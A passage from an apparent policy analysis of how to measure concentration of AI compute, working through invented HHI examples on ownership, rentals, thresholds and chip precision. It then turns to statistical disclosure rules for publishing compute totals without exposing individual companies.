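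| Owner | Uses itself | Rents to X | Owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

When capacity is counted by user, X has 60%, A and B have 15% each, and D has 10%. The HHI is 3,600 + 225 + 225 + 100 = 4,150. X uses more than everyone else combined but would be missing from a register of owners, while C would be missing from a register of users. The owner and user figures are both correct, and a law could provide both by requiring each owner to name the customers of each cluster and the capacity each customer rents.

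### Choosing the quantity

The example uses installed capacity. Figures based on training runs would differ greatly for the same companies. If X uses a tenth of its capacity for final training runs and D uses four tenths, their runs take the equivalent of 6 and 4 units. X would then look one and a half times as large as D, although it has six times as much compute.

A large laboratory could realistically use only a tenth of its research-and-development compute for the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research-and-development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to such runs. Timing makes run totals an even less accurate measure of annual compute. If runs are counted in the year they end, a developer whose largest run ends on 2 January may report almost no compute for the year before.

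An analyst using BIS's six-month notices would have had to keep planned clusters separate from finished ones. Pilz and colleagues found about 830,000 H100s and similar H200s in operating clusters and another 920,000 H100s in planned ones, so including plans would have more than doubled the count. They left 113 planned systems out of their analysis. If D announced a 50-unit cluster and the analyst counted it immediately, D would go from last place to first, with 40% of the enlarged total.

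### Assigning compute to a controller

Rental contracts can change who controls compute without changing who owns it. On Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, the five frontier labs with the most compute used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. OpenAI used 28% of that, and the HHI among the five was about 2,220. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If that deal had already applied in December, Anthropic's share would have risen from 19% to 24%, xAI's would have halved to 5%, and the HHI would have been about 2,360, while the ownership figures would have stayed the same.

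When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to another company's model through its own cloud service, it is not obvious which company to count as the user of the compute, because the model's developer cannot necessarily reassign those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows each developer's own accounting. Anthropic pays for this compute and records all the revenue, so the estimate for Anthropic includes it. The estimate for OpenAI excludes it because, before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute and recorded only 20% of the revenue.

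OpenAI appears to have about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute. Excluding cloud-hosted compute from Anthropic's total, of which it is roughly 10%, raises the ratio to about 1.6. Leaving Anthropic's total unchanged and adding cloud-hosted compute to OpenAI's, using the upper estimate of 25%, raises the ratio to about 1.8. For a study of power, a reporting rule should probably exclude this compute from both developers' totals and assign it to the cloud company, which decides how the chips are used next.

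Joint ventures raise a similar problem for owners. Some of xAI's data centres have outside co-owners, and Meta's Hyperion site will too. Epoch AI attributes such sites informally to the technology company, without applying strict legal tests. If 10 of B's 30 units belonged to a venture that B owned equally with an investment fund, an analyst could handle them in three ways:

| Treatment of the venture's 10 units | B's share | HHI |
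|---|---|---|
| All to B, which runs the cluster | 30% | 3,000 |
| Half to B, half to the fund | 25% | 2,750 |
| To the venture as a separate company | 20% | 2,600 |

If the fund has no say in what runs on the chips, counting all 10 as B's makes the most sense. Treating the venture as a separate company would let B look smaller by changing the paperwork.

Subsidiaries can distort the figure even more. If A held its 40 units in four subsidiaries that each reported 10, an analyst who didn't realize A owned them all would calculate an HHI of 1,800 and name B as the largest owner. BIS's draft in the Federal Register did not tell affiliated companies to combine their reports. New York's ownership statements could help, but only for companies that train frontier models.

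### Matching dates and removing duplicates

C's report might be six months older than the others. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, C's 20 units would have grown to about 35 by the common date, putting C ahead of B. The HHI would fall only slightly, to about 2,890, so the ranking is more sensitive to this error than the HHI is.

Adjusting old figures by an average growth rate is risky because big clusters come online in large steps. C might have added nothing in those six months, or doubled. Outsiders often have to accept this uncertainty. Pilz and colleagues, for example, usually date a system from its first public report, and they think most of those dates are a few weeks to a few months late.

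Double counting is likely whenever both sides of a rental have to report. If A, B, C and D reported what they owned and X reported what it used, the filings would add up to 160 units in a market of 100. The HHI from those filings would be about 2,580, which is lower than the correct figure for either owners or users. So double counting can make a market look more competitive than it is, as well as larger.

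Real leasing chains can be longer. Epoch AI's cluster data include a planned phase of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The developer was expected to lease it to Oracle, which would lease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All three could plausibly claim to have "come into possession" of the cluster, the phrase in BIS's draft. If each reported the whole cluster, it would be counted three times. Giving each cluster an identifier would solve this, as long as every party in the chain used the same one.

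Upgrades need similar care. When an owner substantially changes a cluster, Epoch AI creates a new entry and links it to the old one, so that an analyst can drop the old entry once the new cluster is running. Pilz and colleagues also excluded 92 entries as possible duplicates, a label they generally used only when they saw more than a 25% chance of duplication. They had to judge this from news reports and company announcements, while an official with addresses and serial numbers would seldom have to guess.

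### Clusters below the threshold

The invented figures so far cover every cluster in the market. Suppose the market also had another 50 units of compute, in 100 clusters of half a unit each, all below the reporting threshold of one unit. The reports would not change, so A would still appear to have 40% of the compute and the HHI would still appear to be 3,000.

If each small cluster has a different owner, A's true share is 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the true HHI is about 1,340. If A owns all the small clusters, its share is 90 out of 150, or 60%, and the HHI is about 4,220. The reports therefore either overstate or understate concentration, but they don't include the ownership data needed to tell which. The figures for users are just as uncertain, because X's true share is 40% if it rents none of the small clusters and 73% if it rents them all.

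An analyst who knows how much the reports cover can at least calculate limits. Let f be the fraction of all compute in the reports, H the HHI calculated from the reports alone, and s the leader's reported percentage share. The unreported part of the total, in percent, is u = 100 × (1 − f). Then:

Lowest possible HHI = f² × H

Highest possible HHI = f² × H + (f × s + u)² − (f × s)²

The lowest value assumes that countless tiny owners hold the unreported compute. The highest assumes that the leader holds all of it, since adding to the largest share raises the sum of squares the most. With the reported shares of A, B, C and D, the limits are:

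| Share of compute in the reports | Lowest possible HHI | Highest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 70 | 8,310 |
| 44% | 580 | 5,690 |
| Two thirds | 1,330 | 4,220 |
| 90% | 2,430 | 3,250 |

The formula gives a useful answer if the register covers 90% of the total, but it rules out almost nothing if the register covers only 15%. An analyst can't work out the coverage from a register that has a reporting threshold, so they need a separate estimate of the total before using the formula.

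A fixed threshold also distorts comparisons between years. If every cluster in the example grew to slightly more than twice its size, each owner's true share would stay the same, but the 100 small clusters would pass the threshold and enter the records. If they had different owners, A's reported share would fall from 40% to 27%, and competition might appear to have increased.

Thresholds for models have the same problem. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A falling HHI among those models could mean that small developers had caught up with large ones, or only that more small developers had trained models above the threshold. An analyst could tell which by following the same companies from year to year, if those companies had also reported while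 below the threshold.

### Finding the total

Even the world total depends on whether the analyst counts chips sold or chips in operation. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if chips take three months to go into service after delivery, and about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million is 9%, 11% or 15% of these totals, respectively. It is 28% of the total for the five leading laboratories, but that total leaves out every other developer, including all the Chinese ones.

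The choice of total can also reverse the effect of counting users instead of owners. In the invented market, counting by user made compute look more concentrated. In the real world, with a total of 16 million, the five laboratories used about 38%, while the five largest owners held 71% of the compute sold. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Google DeepMind used only about a tenth. Much of the rest of Google's compute went to cloud customers and Google's own products. Counting those products as use by Google would raise its share, so a law has to specify whether the user is the laboratory or the whole company.

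### Capacity abroad

American reporting would leave out a sizeable part of the world's compute. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance in March 2025 and China about 15%, measured by where the machines are located. The shares by owner or user would differ, because American companies also own clusters abroad and foreign companies can rent machines in the United States.

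Epoch AI's ownership data group Chinese companies together, which works for comparing countries but overstates concentration among companies. If Chinese companies hold 15% of the total, counting them as one holder adds 225 to the HHI, while five equal companies would add only 45. The data also leave out compute that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds, and they leave out smuggled chips unless the user turns on a separate estimate.

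Outsiders can partly fill the gap without Chinese filings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures, the site's cooling equipment and what is known about Huawei's chips to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. This method works for a large, recognisable campus, but the published data on many smaller sites are deliberately vague. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, because Chinese owners reportedly became less open after American think tanks wrote about them. Two nearly equal clusters of 149,000 and 151,000 chips would therefore appear as 100,000 and 200,000.

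An analyst with only American filings could sensibly publish shares of American-owned compute and label them as such. Those figures would show whether one American company was increasing its lead over the others, but not whether it dominated compute worldwide.

### Peak speed as a common unit

The invented example also assumes that a unit means the same thing for every chip. If the figures are for 16-bit arithmetic and A, B and C have chips that run twice as fast at 8 bits, their 8-bit capacities are 80, 60 and 40. If D has Nvidia's Rubin chips, which by Nesov's figure are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits, its 10 units become 44. Switching to 8-bit figures would then double D's share to 20% and put it ahead of C, even though every company's chips stayed the same.

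The choice of numerical precision already affects comparisons between countries. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, American clusters have about five times the performance of Chinese clusters at 16-bit precision. The ratio rises to nearly eight when each machine is measured at the lowest precision its chips support, presumably because more of the Chinese chips lack fast 8-bit arithmetic.

Peak speed can mislead even when everyone uses the same precision. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but can match it on some inference work because its memory is fast. A developer that used H20s to serve customers would therefore look much smaller than it was. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak than the H100, but the research firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training, so peak speed could overstate its usefulness for that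 work. An analyst who knew the number and model of the chips could redo the conversion for each purpose.

### How the real rules score

The table scores each regime on the five things a concentration figure requires. "Yes" means an analyst could use the information as filed, and "partly" means the information covers only some holders or needs conversion. The scores apply only if the analyst can see the confidential filings.

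| Regime | Who controls it | How much | Date | Total | Common method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| BIS draft rule, 2024 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| California and Illinois laws | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| New York law | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| EU data-centre database | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
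| Proposed EIA survey | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| US securities filings | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

The 2023 order gets the only "yes" for amount because it required reporting of each cluster's total computing power. The EU AI Act scores reasonably well for an index of training compute if the AI Office requests the documentation, but it would score worse for an index of hardware. The state laws get partial credit on method because they define which stages of training count, though they don't require anyone to report the result.

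The energy surveys provide better dates and totals than the AI laws do. Because they measure electricity and include ordinary servers, they may be most useful for estimating coverage. If the EIA's form separated AI equipment from the rest, analysts could use its national total to approximate f in the formula above and calculate the shares from the largest owners' cluster reports. The FTC could obtain those reports under its existing powers, so the United States could build a decent estimate from two separate collections without creating a new register.

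### What compulsory data would add to public sources

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers a small and uneven share of AI chips. Pilz and colleagues counted about 1.2 million chips in operating clusters, against outside estimates of 9.6 to 13.1 million produced. Partly from this comparison, they estimate their overall coverage at 10–20%. They found between 20% and 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPU chips. Nvidia's customers often announce their purchases, whereas Google installs its chips in its own buildings and has little reason to publicise them.

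The bias would badly distort shares for individual companies. The dataset contains 149,000 H100s at Meta and 8,000 at Google, or about 19 to 1. Public reports put the figures at 350,000 for Meta and 170,000 for Google, or about 2 to 1, not counting Google's TPUs. The dataset also has more H100s at Meta than at Microsoft, although public estimates for Microsoft range from 475,000 to 855,000. A single machine can also shift the results, since Colossus alone provided over a fifth of the American performance in the dataset.

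Public sources have improved a lot since then. In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 large American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, its satellite and permit research covered 86 sites and 44% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The count had reached 99 by late November. For some sites, Epoch AI names both the chip owner and the developer, such as Amazon and Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. This is the kind of record needed for the invented table, and Epoch AI produced it without anyone having to file a report.

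At 44% coverage, though, the limits in the earlier table are still very wide. Epoch AI's estimates from chip sales narrow them by accounting for chips whose location is unknown. If Google owns 25% of the total and the other four large owners share another 46%, the HHI by owner is at least about 1,150, however the rest is divided. Mandatory reports could replace that minimum with an actual figure, especially if they also covered the smaller cloud companies that public sources track poorly.

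Reporting would improve data on compute users more. Epoch AI bases its 2025 estimate for Anthropic mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity its rival had, and OpenAI might well have reason to skew that number. Project Rainier, Amazon's data-centre project for Anthropic, offers a rough check, but a direct report from Anthropic and its cloud suppliers would be much better evidence.

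Outsiders also struggle to estimate how much compute a laboratory has when it shares its parent company's chips. The top of Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind is about two and a half times the bottom, because satellite images can't show how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, advertising and cloud customers. For SpaceXAI, which mostly used two well-known sites in Memphis, the range is only 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Google could remove most of the uncertainty about DeepMind by reporting how many chips of each model it had assigned to the laboratory on a given day.

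## Publishing totals without exposing companies

A government with good figures on compute would still have to decide what to publish. Statistics agencies routinely collect companies' sales, payrolls and output in confidence and publish only the totals. This protects individual restaurants well because there are so many of them. It is harder with AI compute, where BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies would have anything to report.

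### Tests for a safe total

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) advises European statistics offices on this problem. It defines disclosure as someone learning something new about a person or organisation from released data. For business figures, the most likely snooper is a competitor, which knows its own figure and the industry.

Suppose two companies own all the large clusters and an agency publishes their combined capacity. Each company can subtract its own capacity from the total to find the other's exactly. To prevent this, the **minimum-respondent rule** allows the agency to publish a total only if enough companies contributed to it, usually at least three. *Magnitude tabular data*, the chapter on business totals in sdcTools' handbook, adds that the agency should first combine the returns of companies with the same owner.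 Otherwise one company with three subsidiaries could meet the minimum by itself.

A total from three respondents can still expose a company if one or two of them hold most of it. Under the **dominance rule**, the agency withholds a total when the *n* largest companies hold more than *k* percent of it. Some agencies test only the largest company, which can fail badly. With a 90% limit, holdings of 50, 49 and 1 would pass, yet the company with 49 could subtract its own holdings from the total and learn that its larger rival had at most 51.

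The **p-percent rule** deals with that case directly. The agency withholds the total if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

where X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest holdings. The left side is what everyone else holds. It is also the error in the second-largest company's best estimate of the leader, because that company can subtract its own holding but not the others'.

If p is 15 and four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10, the companies other than the two largest hold 30 in total. That is more than 15% of the leader's 40, so the agency may publish the total of 100. The company with 30 could then conclude only that the leader had at most 70. If three companies hold 60, 35 and 5, the smallest company's 5 is less than 15% of the leader's 60, which is 9, so the agency withholds the total. If the agency published it, the company with 35 could conclude that the leader had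 at most 65, an estimate only 8% too high.

| Holdings | HHI | Held by the others | 15% of the largest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 30 | 6 | Publish |
| 45, 43, 12 | 4,018 | 12 | 6.75 | Publish |
| 60, 35, 5 | 4,850 | 5 | 9 | Withhold |
| 50, 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 7.5 | Withhold |
| 80, and twenty holdings of 1 | 6,420 | 19 | 12 | Publish |

The handbook recommends this rule over a dominance test on the two largest companies, which withholds some totals unnecessarily. The dominance limit equivalent to p = 15 is about 87% of the total. The holdings of 45, 43 and 12 would fail that test because the two largest companies hold 88%, even though the second company's estimate of the leader's holding would be 27% too high, well over the 15% this rule requires.

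The p-percent rule tends to suppress totals when concentration is highest. A market's total always fails the rule if the market has only two companies or if one company holds more than 87% of it. The last row is an exception because the many small holders together make the leader's figure harder to estimate from the total.

Today's overall total would easily pass the p-percent rule. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute and that the companies outside the top five own 29%. An agency could therefore publish the total now, but it might have to stop if two companies pulled far ahead of the rest, which is when the public would most need the number. Withholding the total would give some warning of concentration, but the warning would be hard to interpret because agencies keep the value of p secret and also withhold some harmless figures to protect sensitive ones.

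Suppose an agency published AI capacity by state but withheld Tennessee's figure because xAI's Memphis sites dominated it. If the agency published the national total and every other state's figure, anyone could calculate Tennessee's by subtraction, so the agency would have to withhold another state's figure too. Breaking the total down by chip type or purpose would create the same problem.

The rule also assumes that each company knows only its own holding, which is unlikely here. In the market of 40, 30, 20 and 10, suppose the companies with 30 and 20 announce their capacity, as OpenAI has done. The company with 10 can then subtract those figures and its own from the published total to get the leader's 40 exactly. An agency can adapt the formula for companies that pool their knowledge, but it rarely knows which companies have done so or what they shared. Nvidia is an especially difficult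 case because its own sales account for much of any total. If it subtracted them, the remainder would be mostly chips designed by Google, Amazon and other competitors.

### Leaks through an index

Publishing percentages instead of capacity does not solve the problem. Suppose three companies exist, and an agency reports that the largest has 60% and that the HHI is 4,850. Call the other two shares x and y:

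x + y = 100 − 60 = 40

x² + y² = 4,850 − 60² = 1,250

Squaring the first equation gives x² + 2xy + y² = 1,600. Subtracting 1,250 leaves 2xy = 350, so xy = 175. The only two numbers that add to 40 and multiply to 175 are 35 and 5, so anyone can work out all three companies' shares.

With four companies, the public can't calculate the other three shares from the top share and the HHI, but a competitor that knows its own share can calculate the remaining two. If the top share is 40% and the HHI is 3,000, a company with 10% knows that the other two shares add up to 50% and that the squares of those percentages add up to 1,300, so the shares must be 30% and 20%. Keeping the total secret would make it harder for a company to know its own share, though outside estimates of the total would still let it work out its share roughly.

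Publishing only the HHI still reveals roughly how large the leading company is, because its percentage share must lie between the HHI divided by 100 and the square root of the HHI. An HHI of 3,000 puts that share between 30% and 55%, while an HHI of 9,000 puts it between 90% and 95%, so the range narrows as one company becomes more dominant.

Rounding helps a good deal. If the agency rounded the HHI in the three-company example to the nearest thousand and published 5,000, the second company's share could be anywhere from about 27% to nearly 40%. Readers would still know that the market was extremely concentrated.

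### What agencies publish from confidential returns

The US Census Bureau has published concentration figures for decades. For each industry it gives the combined share of the 4, 8, 20 and 50 largest companies, and an HHI for the 50 largest. The Census Bureau's *Concentration Ratios* (2006), based on returns for 2002, shows how uneven the results can be:

| Industry | Companies | Share of the four largest | HHI |
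|---|---|---|---|
| Beet sugar | 12 | 79.5% | 2,082 |
| Cane sugar refining | 13 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Malt | 16 | 91.4% | 2,192 |
| Snack foods other than nuts | 267 | 74.8% | Withheld |

A dozen respondents can evidently be enough for publication, so the small number of AI companies doesn't by itself rule it out. The bureau doesn't say which test each withheld figure failed. It may have withheld the HHI for snack foods because the index, unlike the four-company figure, would have revealed the leader's share.

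The Census Bureau's current practice is similar. According to its *2022 Economic Census Methodology*, the bureau excludes rows with fewer than three firms and sometimes replaces a withheld number with a range. Its *Disclosure* states that the number of establishments in a table does not count as a disclosure. A compute agency that followed this practice could usually publish the number of clusters even when it had to withhold their capacity.

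Compulsory returns have an advantage over public accounts because they can include private companies. The Federal Reserve (2023) compared two measures of the four largest companies' combined share of broad industries in 2002, one calculated from listed companies' data and the other taken from the census, and found a correlation of only 10%. An index of AI compute based only on listed companies could be similarly inaccurate, since several of the largest users have been private.

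However, the census would be far too slow for AI. It takes place every five years, and the Census Bureau released its concentration tables for 2022 in April 2025, almost 28 months after the year ended (*New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available*, 2025). If the world's stock of AI compute tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, it would grow about thirteenfold in that time.

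Surveys by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offer a closer precedent. BIS tells respondents that their answers may be used publicly only in aggregated form, without naming any organisation. It has published reports on that basis, including *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023).

In January 2024, the month of its AI survey, BIS also began a compulsory survey of how American companies obtain older types of chips. By December it had published findings on how much critical industries relied on Chinese manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said these findings would help the government respond to "overconcentration". BIS also lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys it has conducted, presumably the January AI survey, but it has published no comparable findings from it. The secrecy clause protects individual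 answers, but under the terms it already used, BIS could probably have published a total that didn't expose any company.

### Industries where the law names companies

Some compulsory reports are public, with the company's name attached. The EIA surveys American power plants with at least 1 MW of capacity and publishes each plant's name, owner, location, fuel and capacity. It also publishes plants' output but withholds some commercial details, such as what plants in competitive markets pay for fuel.

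Banks disclose even more. Every insured American bank files a quarterly "call report" on its balance sheet and income, and regulators post most of it online under the bank's name. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also publishes each branch's deposits once a year. Officials use those figures to calculate an HHI when two banks want to merge, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Regulators do keep examiners' ratings of individual banks secret.

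People accepted this for reasons that only partly apply to AI. For much of the twentieth century, most power plants belonged to utilities with local monopolies. Regulators set the utilities' prices according to their costs, so customers had a strong claim to see the figures. Plants also share a grid, and planners need to know what is connected to it. In banking, the government insures deposits, and depositors and other banks want to know whether an institution is sound. AI developers have neither guaranteed returns nor insured deposits. But their largest data centres do affect everyone on the same grid, which is a stronger reason to publish their power demand than their chip counts.

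Two other features would carry over well. Competitors disclose the same things at the same time, so none has to go first. The rules also separate a company's size from the details that a rival or a thief could exploit. The EIA publishes data on named power plants but proposes to keep data centres' answers confidential, which shows that one agency can handle both public and confidential data. Lawmakers decide which of the two compute data should be.

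### Designs for publishing compute

All the designs below assume that companies must first report their capacity to someone. The last column gives the further legal change each would need.

| Design | What the public learns | What it exposes | Further legal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide bands | A range for the HHI or the top share | Little, unless the bands are narrow | Permission to publish bands, if existing terms forbid it |
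| Delayed release | Older company figures | Past size and growth | A date when confidentiality ends |
| Yearly index from a statistics office | The HHI or top share, when it passes the tests | Possibly every share, if there are very few companies | Authority for the office to receive the reports |
| Access for accredited researchers | Findings that pass a disclosure check | Individual records, but only to approved people | Permission for research access |
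| Joint computation on encrypted data | Only the agreed result | Anything that readers can deduce from the result | None if voluntary, otherwise a duty to take part |
| Named company totals | Each company's capacity, and any index based on it | Each company's size, but not its sites or models | A statute that makes the totals public |

Wide bands would be the easiest to introduce, but more than one is needed above an HHI of 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated. If the top band were "above 1,800", a rise from 2,000 to 6,000 would go unnoticed, but bands 1,000 points wide would show it.

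Bands also fit a recent change in American policy. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) has required the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis since June 2026 to prefer rounding, grouping and ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort, and they may no longer protect them with "noise" (random changes to the data). The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives accuracy as the reason. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that the public will get less detail, less privacy or both.

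The ban on noise would matter less for compute than for small towns, because with so few companies, noise large enough to protect the largest one would make the total too inaccurate to be useful. For example, if one company held 60 of 100 units, an agency would have to change the total by 9 units to blur that company's holding by 15%.

Capacity figures quickly lose their commercial value, so releasing them after a delay protects companies while still making the history public. But after a two-year delay, the companies' shares of capacity may have changed, and a government that wanted to act before a lead became decisive could not wait that long. A delay of six months to a year seems a better compromise.

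A statistics office could publish a yearly index more independently than a safety or export-control agency, because it doesn't grant licences or block models. It should probably publish either the top share or the HHI, and both only when there are enough companies to prevent the calculation above.

Researchers with access to the full records could answer questions that an index leaves open, such as whether a company's growing share came from buying chips or renting them. The Census Bureau already lets approved outsiders work in secure data centres. Its handbook for them, *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), covers the requests they must make before taking results out. APDU points out that such access is costly and requires special permission and confidentiality agreements. Such access also wouldn't help if the main finding were itself an HHI that identified three companies.

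Joint computation would let companies produce a total without showing anyone their figures. Suppose a company with 40 units splits that number into 17, 95 and −72, and sends one piece to each of three independent offices. Every other company does the same with random pieces of its own. Each office adds up the pieces it has received, and the three sums together give the correct total, although no office has seen any company's holding. To obtain the HHI, each company also splits the square of its holding in the same way. The offices then calculate

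HHI = 10,000 × (sum of the squares) / (total)²

A more elaborate version can do the final division without revealing the total. Employers in Boston have used joint computation to calculate the local gender pay gap without showing one another their payrolls.

The inputs are hard to check. If a company enters 30 instead of 40, officials can't compare the figure with its electricity bill because they never see it. The technique may suit governments better than companies. If the United States and the EU each held a verified register, they could calculate a combined index without exchanging the registers.

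The public would learn most from totals published under each company's name. A statute could require each large company to publish, for the same day every year, how much capacity it owned and how much it used. Anyone could then calculate concentration by owner or by user, and correct any errors in the official calculation. Companies could report details of their sites, customers and models in a separate confidential filing. BIS used a similar arrangement for comments on its 2024 proposal. According to the Federal Register, anyone who submitted business secrets also had to supply a public version and justify what they left out.

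Consent could achieve some of this without a new disclosure statute. When a total might expose a company's figure, statistics agencies sometimes get a waiver from that company and then apply the p-percent rule to protect the others. With holdings of 60, 35 and 5, a waiver from the largest company would not be enough, because the agency would still have to protect the second-largest company's figure from the largest. The remainder of 5 is just below the required 15% of 35, which is 5.25. If both companies signed waivers, the agency could publish the total. A government might ask for waivers from companies that want its cloud contracts.

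The EU's foreign-trade statistics use a different default, under which the agency applies its special protection only to companies that ask for it. If compute reporting worked this way, the companies with the most to hide would be the first to request protection.

### Objections on security and competition

No published proposal appears to include a concentration index calculated from mandatory compute reports. The closest are the capacity reports that Pilz and colleagues suggest mainly for officials' own use and the environmental reports in the Beyer-Barragán bill.

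Security officials could object to publishing even a national total, because it would help China judge how far behind it is. An attacker might also use totals for named companies to choose which one to steal from. These risks are real but fairly small for the largest companies, whose data centres outsiders already track by satellite. Pilz and colleagues note that commercial databases of data centres, such as one from SemiAnalysis, also exist but are not available for public analysis. A foreign government or a wealthy competitor can probably buy better data than a voter can find. Publication would reveal more about a laboratory like Google DeepMind, which outsiders find hard to measure.

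The competition objection is more serious for cloud companies. If a few sellers can see one another's capacity, they may find it easier to hold back construction and keep prices high. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited tractor suppliers in the United Kingdom from exchanging recent, detailed sales data among themselves for a similar reason, and the EU's courts upheld the decision. A yearly public total would be much less detailed, and customers and new competitors would see it too. Lawmakers could reduce the danger further by leaving out planned and unused capacity, the figures a cartel would most want.

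Companies might also report less honestly if they expected rivals to see their figures. sdcTools warns that a company whose figure others can deduce may refuse to answer the next survey, or answer inaccurately if the survey is compulsory. An agency that planned to publish named totals would therefore need independent checks from the start.
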